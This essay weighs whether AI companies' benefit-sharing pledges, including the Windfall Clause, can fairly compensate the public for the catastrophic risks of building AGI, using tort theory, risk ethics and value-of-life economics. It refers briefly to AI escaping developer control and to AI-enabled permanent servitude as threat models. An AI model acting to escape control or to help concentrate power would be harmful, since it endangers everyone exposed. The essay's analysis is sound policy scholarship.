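# Can Sharing AI's Gains Make Up for the Risks of Building AGI?

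## When a benefit can make an imposed risk fair

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build it. Leaders of these companies have warned that such a system could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe like that would affect people who never bought an AI product and never agreed to the attempt to build AGI. Philosophers call it a risk imposition when one party's activity exposes another to a chance of harm in this way.

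The same companies promise that everyone will gain. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter, and that Google DeepMind describes its mission in similar terms. A benefit-sharing pledge is a promise by a company or state to pass part of AI's gains to people who neither own nor build it. Whether such a pledge could make the risk a fair exchange depends on the older, more general question of when a benefit makes it fair to endanger someone who did not ask for the risk.

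### Who carries the risk and who gains

In November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq. Its prospectus for investors included a warning that sufficiently advanced AI could bring "catastrophic or existential risks to society" unless its makers build and release it responsibly. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* quoted the passage, along with the company's admission that it could give no assurance that its safeguards would be adequate. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warning gives no probability. But it is consistent with what chief executive Dario Amodei has repeatedly said in public about models that escape their developers' control.

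Investors who read the warning could decide not to buy. The rest of the world bears the same risk without that choice and gets much less of the gain. After the listing, Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion. According to NPR, each of its seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion, and its 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion. Customers also gain, because they pay for a product only when they expect it to be worth more to them than its price.

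Some of the gain will spread further without any pledge. Dennis and colleagues note that software spreads more easily than physical technology and that market forces alone might bring AI's benefits to poorer countries over time. They also note that AI needs computing hardware and reliable internet access, which many people in those countries lack. So the claim that most gains go to owners and customers holds for now and probably for the near future, though a large enough fall in the price of medicines or food could weaken it. A catastrophe, however, could harm people whether or not they have internet access.

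### Reciprocal and one-sided risk

Everyone imposes some risk on others, and most of it calls for no payment. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) examined tort law, the branch of law that decides when one person must pay for harm to another. He argued that people have a right to compensation when they are injured by a nonreciprocal, or one-sided, risk. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so the risk is reciprocal and each pilot must put up with the ordinary danger from the other. A pilot who flies over houses imposes a nonreciprocal risk, because the people below do nothing to endanger the pilot. Fletcher explained the law on animals in the same way. Most households have pets, children or friends who create small risks for the neighbours, and these roughly cancel out, but someone who brings an unruly horse into the city goes beyond the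 shared level of risk.

Careful conduct does not remove the right. One of Fletcher's two main cases is a 1910 Minnesota dispute in which a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably but still held the shipowner liable.

Courts often reason differently. Under what Fletcher called the paradigm of reasonableness, a judge weighs a risk's social benefits against its harms, and if the benefits are greater, the victim bears the loss. The case for building AGI often takes this form. In a passage NPR quoted, Amodei writes that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits". He is referring to humanity as a whole, which can gain even if some people face more risk than their share of the benefits justifies. Fletcher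 thought his own approach protected individuals better. He held that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk, and that compensation is "a surrogate" for that security when someone takes it away.

By this standard AGI development is one-sided, even though the developers would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else. Fletcher compares the risks that each party creates for the other, and a farmer who has never used a computer creates none for an AI laboratory. The risk that a pilot imposes on people in the houses below is one-sided for the same reason, even though the pilot would also be in the crash.

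Fletcher wrote that society may need an uneven distribution of risk, so long as the injured can recover their losses. He did not conclude that the victims of one-sided risk may stop the activity. He also excused people who acted under compulsion or could not have known of the danger. A developer that discloses the danger in its prospectus cannot plead ignorance. It has a stronger case for compulsion, since Sam Altman of OpenAI describes the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war". But Fletcher's example of compulsion is a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman. Companies that chose to enter the race look more like people who take up blasting or crop dusting, who, Fletcher observed, typically do so voluntarily and knowing the risks.

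### Why not allow any crossing that comes with payment?

If money can substitute for security, a developer might ask why it should need anyone's permission. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictured a person's rights as a boundary around her and asked why a legal system should ever forbid others to cross it if they compensate her. Full compensation, as he defined it, leaves the victim no worse off than she would have been if the other person had not acted.

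One of Nozick's answers is that paying only full compensation divides the gains in an unfair and arbitrary way. Suppose a factory owner would pay up to $1,000 for the right to run machines at night, and the neighbour would accept anything from $200 upwards. If they negotiated, they could settle on any price in between. If the owner may simply start the machines and pay full compensation, the neighbour always gets $200 and the owner always keeps the other $800. Nozick distinguished full compensation from "market compensation", the price the two sides would have agreed on beforehand, and he thought the best way to discover that price was to let them negotiate.

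Another answer is that compensating people only for injuries leaves some of their fear uncompensated. A man who hears that his neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger tells the same man that he may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month afraid, even if the stranger offers $500 more than would make up for the injury. If the stranger then picks somebody else, nobody pays the man for his month of fear. Nozick went on to imagine a person who announces a dangerous act and offers to compensate everyone whom the announcement frightens, and remarked that almost nobody could afford to do this. A company that warns of catastrophe while it continues to build AGI is in a similar position, though it has a different aim and hopes that the harm never comes.

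Nozick briefly gave further reasons. Some injuries, most obviously death, may be beyond compensation. A system of paid crossings uses people as means to other people's ends. The person who crosses may turn out to be unable to pay.

Full compensation, as Nozick defines it, depends on how the victim would have fared otherwise. He raised but set aside the question of whether it matters if her position would have worsened anyway the next day. AI companies rely on a similar baseline when they argue that a less careful rival would build the technology if they did not. Amodei made this argument about authoritarian powers in the essay that NPR quoted. If he is right, a careful developer adds little risk, or even removes some, and owes correspondingly little. But every developer can make the same argument about the others. If each measures its debt against a world in which the rest carry on, the debts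 add up to much less than the risk they create together. A fair calculation has to treat the race as one activity and compare it with a world without the race.

### Hansson's condition

Fletcher and Nozick mostly discussed harms that happen. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson studied risks themselves, starting with a problem he credited to Nozick, which is how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that chance is itself a violation. Forbidding every such chance would make society impossible. A person who drives through a town very slightly raises every resident's risk of being run over, and nobody thinks that each resident may forbid the trip. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, showed that the usual solutions also fail. Setting a probability below which the right no longer applies is arbitrary, because a theory of rights doesn't determine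 where the limit should be.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses ignores how they are distributed. Hansson gave the example of a polluting factory whose economic value to the whole population outweighs the damage to health. The people who live next to it bear all of the health risk but receive only a small share of the money. The factory still passes a standard risk-benefit analysis, which doesn't account for this unfairness.

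His own proposal, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, a right that holds unless something outweighs it. The exposed person's membership in "an equitable system for risk-taking" that works to her own advantage can outweigh it. Traffic meets this condition reasonably well. Other people's cars endanger her, but she may drive too, and even if she does not, ambulances and food deliveries come by road. The factory does not meet it, because its neighbours individually lose more than they gain, however well the country does.

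Unlike Fletcher's distinction, this condition leaves room for benefit-sharing. A villager will never impose a comparable risk on an AI company, so the risk can never become reciprocal, but she could still benefit overall if the system gave her enough in return. The word "equitable" adds a further requirement, however. A scheme that left her one dollar better off and its owners a trillion dollars richer would work to her advantage, but few people would call it equitable. The legal scholar Gregory Keating made a related argument about tort law in *Distributive and Corrective Justice* (2000), which held that fairness in accident law should be more about how a society apportions the burdens and benefits of risky activities and less about correcting individual wrongs.

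### The argument applied to AI

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed the common good principle as a norm for distributing AI's gains. Under this principle, the only acceptable reason to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities, is to benefit everyone, and its makers should follow ethical ideals that most people hold. He offered it as a moral commitment that individuals and firms could adopt at once, and that states might later write into law and treaties. He thought it allowed ordinary profit, since a firm could keep its earnings up to some very high ceiling and pledge only the excess. Others later developed this idea into the Windfall Clause.

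*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives the most explicit argument for linking a share of AI's benefits to exposure to its risks. It describes a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would still bear her share of the risk from superintelligence. Because she shares the danger, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue, it is only fair that a successful outcome should bring her a "commensurate portion" of the gains. They conclude that a path to advanced AI should provide "a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing" to everybody it exposes to risk, which means at least every human alive when the dangerous transition occurs.

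They argue only that anyone who gives fairness some weight should give it more weight here than in ordinary policy, not that fairness outweighs other values. They extend this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider arranging payment for people put at risk by someone else's activity, in proportion to the chance of harm. The principle matters most when nobody could compensate for the loss afterwards, for instance because the victim is dead or the company lacks the funds.

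The main reservation is in a footnote. Risky innovation also helps strangers who never pay for it, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that if policymakers charged innovators for the dangers they spread without crediting them for these benefits, the incentives could be worse than if they did neither. An AI company could reasonably ask that any account of what it owes the villager include the vaccine its systems helped to design, but not before the vaccine exists.

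Compensation is not the usual reason for sharing AI's gains. Dennis and colleagues found three motives behind calls for international benefit-sharing: economic growth and development, the technological independence of poorer countries, and geopolitical advantage. The psychologist Joshua Greene also explained the Shared Benefit Principle, one of the 23 Asilomar principles for AI, without referring to risk. He told Conn (2018), in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, that the point was to declare in advance that advanced AI "is not a private good". People who design a pledge as development aid or good citizenship have no particular reason to match it to the danger, so even a generous pledge can be poor compensation for the risk.

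### Five conditions

These arguments supply the tests for a fair exchange of benefit for risk. There are five.

1. The people who bear the risk receive the payment. Hansson's condition concerns the advantage of the individual who carries the risk, and Bostrom and colleagues include everybody whom the transition endangers. If a chemical plant pays for a concert hall in the capital, it has given something back to society and nothing to the families who live downwind.

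2. The sum is large enough. Nozick's full compensation sets the minimum, and his market compensation, which includes some share of the gain, is usually higher. A quarry owner whose blasting takes $20,000 off the value of a house does not settle the matter with a $500 voucher, even though $500 is more than nothing. What the equivalent sum would be for AGI is a separate and harder calculation.

3. The payment arrives in time. It has to reach people while they can still use it, and ideally before anyone knows whether the harm will occur, which makes it ex ante compensation. A mining company that promises its neighbours a clinic when the mine closes in thirty years offers very little to a neighbour who is seventy.

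4. The people exposed could have refused. A landlord who wants to store fuel in the cellar can offer the tenants a lower rent. If they can turn the offer down and the fuel then stays out, the lower rent is part of a bargain. If the fuel arrives whatever they answer, the landlord has made a decision and attached a discount to it.

5. Somebody can enforce the promise. The owner of a reservoir may sincerely undertake to pay for any flood and then move the reservoir into a subsidiary with no assets. What the neighbours need is a credible commitment, a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep, or that a court or government can make it keep, once keeping it becomes costly.

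A pledge's strength on one of these conditions does not always make up for its weakness on another. A larger sum may excuse some delay, but not a promise that nobody can enforce, because then the sum itself is in doubt. The conditions on timing and refusal raise problems for AI that a better-worded pledge would not remove.

### The timing problem

Most benefit-sharing pledges offer a share of future profits, which will exist only if things go well. Bostrom and colleagues write that the girl in the village gets her portion "if things turn out well". If things turn out badly, there will be no profit to share, and the girl may be dead. Their Risk Compensation Principle is meant above all for cases in which nobody can compensate the victim afterwards, and a share of later profits does not solve that problem.

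Unlike fire insurance, which pays people after they suffer a loss, a share of AI profits pays only if an AI disaster does not happen, when the holder has no loss to be compensated for.

A little arithmetic shows how the terms worsen as the danger grows. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, *L* the loss to one person if it comes, and *B* the value to her of her share if it does not. She breaks even on average when

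(1 − *p*) × *B* = *p* × *L*, so that *B* = *p* × *L* / (1 − *p*).

At a 1% risk, the share must be worth about a hundredth of the loss. At 10% it must be worth a ninth, and at 50% it must equal the whole loss. As the risk rises, the share has to grow, but anyone is less likely to receive it. The formula also assumes that *L* can be expressed as a number when the loss is her life.

The gamble may still be a good one. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation also benefits only if she survives, and many such operations are worth the risk. But the surgeon's conduct is acceptable because the patient weighed the chances and consented. When people are compensated only if a gamble succeeds, its fairness therefore depends heavily on their consent, and nobody has asked them to accept the risks of building AGI.

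Paying in advance avoids part of the difficulty, because a person who receives money today has it in every future, including the bad ones, for as long as those last. The usual objection, that the money does not exist yet, was more convincing when AI companies were small. NPR reported that Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. The market already values the founders' stakes in the tens of billions of dollars, and the founders have pledged to give part of that away. Owners can get cash now for profits they hope the company will make, because their shares are tradable. The public usually cannot sell a promise of a portion of later profits, so it has to wait for the outcome.

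### A payment that nobody could refuse

Even if a pledge reached everyone, was large, came early and was legally binding, a critic could still object that it was not an exchange, because in an exchange each side can walk away. Someone who takes a car from a driveway and leaves its full price in the letterbox has not bought the car. The power to refuse also raises the price above the bare minimum, as Nozick's example of the two prices shows. Without that power, the developer decides how much danger to create, how much compensation it warrants and when to pay, and the people put at risk never agree to any of it.

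Defenders of benefit-sharing can answer that universal consent is impossible to obtain. Eight billion people, many of them children, cannot all sign a contract, and a rule of unanimity would give each of them a veto. Hansson showed that such vetoes would lead to "a society of stalemates", in which one person could block another's car and the other could block the first one's coal fire. Refusal can also harm people. Bostrom and colleagues observe that superintelligence, if it came soon enough, might bring medicine that saves the lives of some people now alive. A healthy person's veto would take that chance from a dying person who has not consented to lose it. On this view, fair terms have to substitute for actual consent, and the right question is whether the people exposed to the risk would have reason to accept the deal.

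The reply succeeds against a requirement of unanimous consent. Nozick accepted a version of it, allowing some boundary crossings with compensation afterwards when prior consent is impossible or very costly to obtain. But he set two limits that count against AI developers. The obstacle to consent must be something other than the victim's refusal, and the permission does not cover acts that people fear even when they know they will be compensated. Imposing a risk of human extinction is a very clear example of such an act.

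Fair terms are also harder to identify than the reply suggests. Hansson pointed out that people follow no single rule for decisions under risk. Someone who judges by the average outcome may accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster for a large enough share of the gains, while someone who looks first at the worst outcome will refuse any share, and neither is plainly irrational. Anyone working out what the villager would have accepted has to choose an attitude to risk for her, and a developer has an interest in choosing one that accepts more risk. People who get a vote on a nearby hazard sometimes turn down the money offered.

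Parliaments, treaties, referendums and regulators that can withhold a licence fall between requiring everyone's consent and requiring no one's. They are crude, and a village in Azerbaijan has little influence over a company in California through any of them. But they can be used to block a project, which a formula for fair terms cannot. The condition of refusal is therefore best read as requiring that some body answerable to the people exposed to the risk could stop the project or change its terms, and that the developer would have to comply.

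## How large the payment would have to be

To be large enough, a payment for a risk must at least match what the people exposed would want for bearing it. Governments already estimate something close to this amount. To weigh the cost of a new crash barrier against the deaths it would prevent, for example, a transport agency uses the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death, judging by their own choices, scaled up to one life.

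The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* lists job choices and consumer purchases among the decisions in which people weigh safety. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 a year less in wages for a job whose yearly risk of death is lower by one in 10,000. Together they give up $10 million a year, and the safer jobs prevent one death a year on average. Their choices put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. This doesn't mean any of them would agree to die for $10 million, because the figure describes how people trade money against small risks and becomes a worse guide as the risks grow.

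The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012 and, after adjusting for prices and growth in real incomes, now values it at $14.2 million for 2025. A round $10 million is therefore cautious. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 (1% × $10 million) to each person who faces it.

### Paying to prevent the risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones did this calculation for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that $100,000 is more than the United States produces per person in a year, which is about $85,000. That seems less strange given that a typical 40-year-old American has about 40 years left to live, and those years are worth about 180 times what an average American consumes in one. If the danger came in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the cost at 5% to 10% of income a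 year. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly by staying at home.

Jones used 1% as a reasonable benchmark for existential risk. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

Jones asked how much a society should spend to lower the risk. In his main case, spending a full year's output would cut a 1% risk to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could cut it below 0.5%. The best policy was then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which left a risk of 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best share averaged 8.1%. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's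 Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, without any special weight on distant generations.

Safety spending is not compensation, but it affects compensation in two ways. First, people exposed to a risk would rather have it removed than be paid for it, if removal is cheaper, so a developer that offers money while neglecting affordable safety work is offering the wrong thing. Second, some risk remains even after heavy spending. If a life is valued at $10 million, the 0.67% risk left in Jones's main case is equivalent to a loss of $67,000 per person.

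The value of a statistical life is based on what people pay to reduce a risk, but a benefit-sharing pledge has to match what they would accept to take one on. These amounts are nearly equal for small risks but diverge for large ones, because people cannot pay more than they own, while there is no limit to what they can ask for.

### A payment that only survivors collect

How much would a pledge have to be worth if, like most, it pays out only when no catastrophe happens? Let *u*(*c*) be the value of living at consumption level *c*, on a scale where death counts as zero. If *d* is the risk of death and *c′* is the consumption that survivors would enjoy, a person should accept the gamble when

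(1 − *d*) × *u*(*c′*) ≥ *u*(*c*).

The size of the payment depends on how much a person values being alive compared with having more to spend. Suppose the value of a year of life, *u*, is 6 at today's consumption, in units where a 1% rise in consumption adds about 0.01. A year of life is then worth six times a year's consumption. If the gamble carries a 10% risk of death, life after it has to be worth 6 / 0.9, or about 6.67, which is 0.67 more than today.

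The payment needed to raise wellbeing by that 0.67 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. At a value of 1, utility is logarithmic (*u* = 6 + ln(*c′*/*c*)), so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and consumption has to rise by about 95%. At a value of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before (*u* = 7 − *c*/*c′*), and consumption has to triple.

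| Risk of death | Consumption needed, logarithmic utility | Consumption needed, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 times today's | 1.06 times today's |
| 5% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 1.95 times | 3 times |
| 14% | 2.7 times | 43 times |
| 25% | 7.4 times | no sum is enough |

With a risk aversion of 2, a person's wellbeing can never exceed 7, however rich she becomes. If it is 6 now, even unlimited wealth would not make up for a risk of more than one in seven (about 14.3%) of losing all of it.

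The value of 6 is close to the one in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; 2024 journal article). The paper divides $10 million by 40 remaining years to get $250,000 a year, then divides that by consumption of about $40,000 a person to get about 6.25. The 1% row also fits these figures. A 6.2% rise on $40,000 is about $2,500 a year, or about $100,000 over 40 years, which is 1% of $10 million.

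Other reasonable inputs change the results, but not by much. In his 2025 paper, Jones put American consumption at $56,000, which lowers the value of a year of life to about 4.5 times consumption. Making up for a 10% risk then takes a 65% rise in consumption, or a doubling at a risk aversion of 2, and the limit moves to about 18%. Using the transport department's current $14.2 million instead of $10 million raises the value back to a little over 6 times consumption.

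The formula also overstates the benefit of AI, because it assumes that consumption would stay at today's level without AGI. American consumption has grown by about 2% a year without AGI, and people would keep that growth if nobody built it. When Jones included this growth, the limit fell by half, from one in seven to 7.1%. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* and likewise found that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks.

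### When the payment is a longer life

Jones calculated the largest one-time risk of extinction that a society should accept in exchange for AI's possible benefits. He considered economic growth of 10% a year and an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes unlimited. He then repeated both calculations assuming that AI would halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

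| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, going from very fast growth to infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk, while doubling lifespans multiplies it several times over. Jones explains that extra years of life are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Added years can directly replace the years that a chance of death takes away, while another million dollars does little for someone who is already comfortable. If he is right, a pledge to guarantee access to new medicine could justify far more risk than a pledge of cash, at least for people who already live well.

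Everyone in Jones's model consumes the same amount, so the gains reach the whole population equally by assumption. The resulting figures therefore don't measure the risk that any actual person should accept. For someone whose income and lifespan stay the same, the acceptable risk is zero.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes longer life the centre of the argument. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still lengthens the average life as long as

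(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. He prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because 170,000 people die every day as things stand.

The 97% depends on the 1,400 years. If medicine added only 20 years, the same inequality would give a limit of 33%. The 97% also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. In an appendix, Bostrom discounts later years, and at his middle rate of 3% a year the limit is about 44%. He concedes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although someone who cared only about the expected number of years would be indifferent.

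The 97% limit comes from comparing launching now with never launching. People could usually also wait, so the limit does not mean they should welcome a launch at, say, 50% risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth of its current level each year. By Bostrom's formula, people now alive do best to wait about nine years, when the risk is 19%. He found that the best delay was usually months or a few years, and that a pause did most good once AGI existed and researchers could test the real system. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and says that it does not by itself support any particular policy.

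People would also disagree about when to launch AGI. Bostrom reasons that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, while the young and comfortable can wait longer. Some people think that life after about 70 adds little, in which case 1,400 years would be poor compensation. He replies that old age is unattractive today mostly because of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure or ease.

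Age doesn't settle anyone's view, however. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and writes that he may not reach 65 because of AI. In *Full Speed Ahead*, he reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the comments on the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would quote its calculation to support going faster, although it leaves out almost all of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper's narrow viewpoint was only one component of a sensible overall view, and not one to endorse on its own.

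The biggest omission for benefit-sharing is who receives the treatment. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but puts the question outside his scope. On his numbers, if a person has only a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment and otherwise lives out her 40 years, the highest risk she should accept falls from 97% to 77%. If she has no chance of getting it, any risk is a loss to her. The argument for accepting great danger therefore works for the world's population only if something guarantees them the treatment, and Bostrom's paper doesn't say what would.

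### Outcomes worse than death

In Bostrom's simple model, a launch leads to either a very long life or immediate death. Critics have pointed to another outcome, in which AI obeys the few people who control it and they use it to hold everyone else in permanent servitude. With medicine that can keep people alive for 1,400 years, each person's servitude could last that long.

To see what this does to the sum, let *s* be the chance of such an ending, and suppose that a year of it is as bad as an ordinary year is good. The condition becomes

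(1 − *x* − *s*) × 1,400 − *s* × 1,400 > 40.

Each percentage point added to *s*, the chance of servitude, lowers the highest acceptable risk of death by two points. When *s* is 25% the limit is 47%, and when *s* is a little under 50% no risk of death is acceptable.

Bostrom limits his paper to what he calls mundane considerations and sets aside those that most educated people would find outlandish. People have enslaved one another for most of recorded history, so it isn't clear why permanent servitude should be excluded as outlandish when a 1,400-year life is not. A better defence is that such an outcome is unlikely, because a ruler whose machines do all the work gains nothing economically from forced labour and could feed everyone at trivial cost. Even so, people would depend entirely on the ruler's goodwill, and enforceable promises exist to prevent that kind of dependence.

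### Payment through cheaper goods

The calculations so far cover how much better life would need to become, but not who would have to make it better. Perhaps nobody needs to promise anything. The economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of an innovation's value goes to its creators. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts his figure at about 2.2% for the American economy outside farming since the Second World War. He estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first, and that their share shrinks over time. The rest goes to everybody else, mainly as cheaper and better products. If the 2.2% figure held for AI, every dollar of gain to its makers would come with about $44 for other people.

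If Anthropic's market value of over $1 trillion fairly reflects its future profits, and Nordhaus's ratio holds, the gain to everyone else is about $44 trillion, or $5,500 for each of the world's eight billion people. At the American value of $10 million a life, that would compensate each person for a risk of death of about one in 1,800. Covering a 1% risk would take about eighteen times as much. Other AI companies would add to the total, and a transformation of the whole economy could be worth far more than share prices now reflect.

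The ratio may not hold for AI either. Nordhaus calculated that if internet-era entrepreneurs had kept 90% of the value they created, this would roughly explain the $6 trillion rise in the value of their companies between 1995 and 2000. His estimate of 2.2% suggests investors were far too hopeful. Today's AI investors could be making the same mistake, in which case the public will get a larger share of the gains than share prices imply. But a few companies might keep much more than 2.2% if rivals cannot copy their models.

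The poorest people would gain the least from lower prices, at least at first, because the gain is proportional to what a person spends. If AI made everything 10% cheaper, an American who spends $40,000 a year could buy about $4,400 more, and a person who spends $800 could buy about $90 more. These gains are equal as a share of spending, but prices will not all fall together. The poorest spend most of their money on food, and Nordhaus left farming out of his estimate. Anyone whose wages fall by more than her costs would also be worse off, even with cheaper goods.

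New crop varieties and generic medicines could change this within a decade or two, so any account of the gains has to include them. Cheaper goods count towards the personal advantage that Hansson requires, but only survivors would receive them, and nobody is obliged to provide them.

### What the same risk is worth to a poor person

The value of a statistical life depends on income, since it measures what people can pay as well as what they want. The American figure therefore rises as Americans get richer, and Jones shows that it rises faster than income. In the version of his model with logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth six times annual consumption to an average American, and about twice their own annual consumption to someone who consumes a fiftieth as much, roughly the level in the least developed countries.

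The payment needed, in dollars, is much larger for rich people than for poor people. For an American living on $40,000 a year, the calculation values a year of life at $240,000 and a 1% risk of death at about $96,000. For a woman living on $800 a year, it values a year of life at about $1,670 and the same risk at about $670. She is 50 times poorer, but the calculation values her risk about 140 times lower. Compensating for a 10% risk would take an extra $38,000 a year for the American and only about $210 a year for her.

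The formula breaks down at a risk aversion of 2, because it gives a negative value to the life of anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living.

Jones infers that people in poor countries would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards, and Bostrom reasons similarly about an early launch. This is partly right, since a woman who may lose a child to malaria has more to gain from a transformed world than a Californian does. But she gains only if the transformation reaches her, and she would accept a low payment because she is poor, not because she cares less about dying. A developer that paid each person only the minimum she would accept could get the consent of the poorest for almost nothing and keep the rest of the gain, like the factory owner in Nozick's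 example.

Governments avoid this within their own borders. The Department of Transportation prescribes a single value for all its analyses, so a barrier in a poor county is valued the same as one in a rich county. Using a single value for the whole world means choosing whose value to use. At the American figure, payment for a 1% risk would be $100,000 each for eight billion people. The total, $800 trillion, is about seven times gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. If the American figure is scaled down by the ratio of average world income to average American income, the payment is roughly $17,000 each, and the total is somewhat more than one year's gross world product.

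For the person living on $800 a year, $17,000 is more than twenty years' consumption. For the American, it is about five months' consumption and far less than he would ask for a 1% risk. Paying him more would satisfy him but treat his life as worth more than hers. An equal payment seems easier to defend. Since people in rich countries need so much money to offset the risk, the best way to make up the difference to them is to lower the risk itself.

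No developer could pay either sum in advance. If Anthropic's owners gave the entire company to humanity at a valuation of $1 trillion, each person would receive $125, which at the American value of life would compensate for a one-in-80,000 risk of death. A large enough payment would have to come from wealth that AI has not yet created.

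## The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI company promises to give the public a rising share of any extreme profits it earns. The company would sign it while such profits were still a remote prospect. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the terms in *The Windfall Clause*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to turn Bostrom's common good principle, a moral norm, into a promise that a court could enforce. They presented the contract as a starting point and wrote that they were "not very confident" companies should adopt it.

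*The Windfall Clause* focuses mainly on inequality. If AI could do most human work, wages might collapse while the shareholders of a few companies collected most of the gains, and the clause would move part of those gains to everyone else. The paper discusses the danger of building AI only briefly. Its conclusion calls a future of concentrated profits undesirable partly because humanity "will have borne the risk of innovations along the way".

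### The parties and the trigger

The company that makes the promise is the signatory. It contracts with the distributor, a separate body that would receive the money and use it for the benefit of humanity. The public is not a party to the contract and would gain only through what the distributor does.

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched several kinds of distributor. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would have experts fund the projects that improve lives most per dollar. An AI for Good Fund would apply AI to widely shared aims such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. A Windfall Trust would hold the money for every living person as an equal beneficiary. If the money is meant to compensate people for a risk, the trust has a clear advantage, because it would reach everyone AGI endangers. A fund that sought the most good per dollar would spend most of its money in the poorest countries,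 and O'Keefe and colleagues noted that people elsewhere might object to receiving nothing.

The payments start when the company's yearly profit before tax reaches a set share of gross world product. A fixed sum in dollars would be a poor trigger, since the same AI that produced the profit might also make the whole economy much larger. O'Keefe and colleagues defined a windfall as 1% of gross world product and found no company in history that had reached it. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06%, and only Saudi Aramco was above 0.1%. In late 2024, the Future of Life Institute observed in *The Windfall Trust* that even the most profitable company was still several hundred billion dollars short of 1%.

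Small payments would begin earlier, at 0.1%. They would give the company practice in paying and the distributor practice in spending, while the sums were too small to fight over. They would also help enforce the contract in court, because a company that had paid for years could hardly claim it never meant to be bound.

### What a very successful firm would owe

The windfall function is the formula that sets how much a company donates based on its profit. As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. In an illustrative version from O'Keefe and colleagues, the rate is zero on profit up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that.

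Suppose a firm's annual profit equals 5% of gross world product. If gross world product is roughly $115 trillion, that is about $5.75 trillion.

| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Size of the slice | Rate | Owed, as a share of gross world product | Owed in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | $115 billion | 0% | 0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1.035 trillion | 1% | 0.009% | $10 billion |
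| 1% to 5% | $4.6 trillion | 20% | 0.8% | $920 billion |
| Total | $5.75 trillion | | 0.809% | $930 billion |

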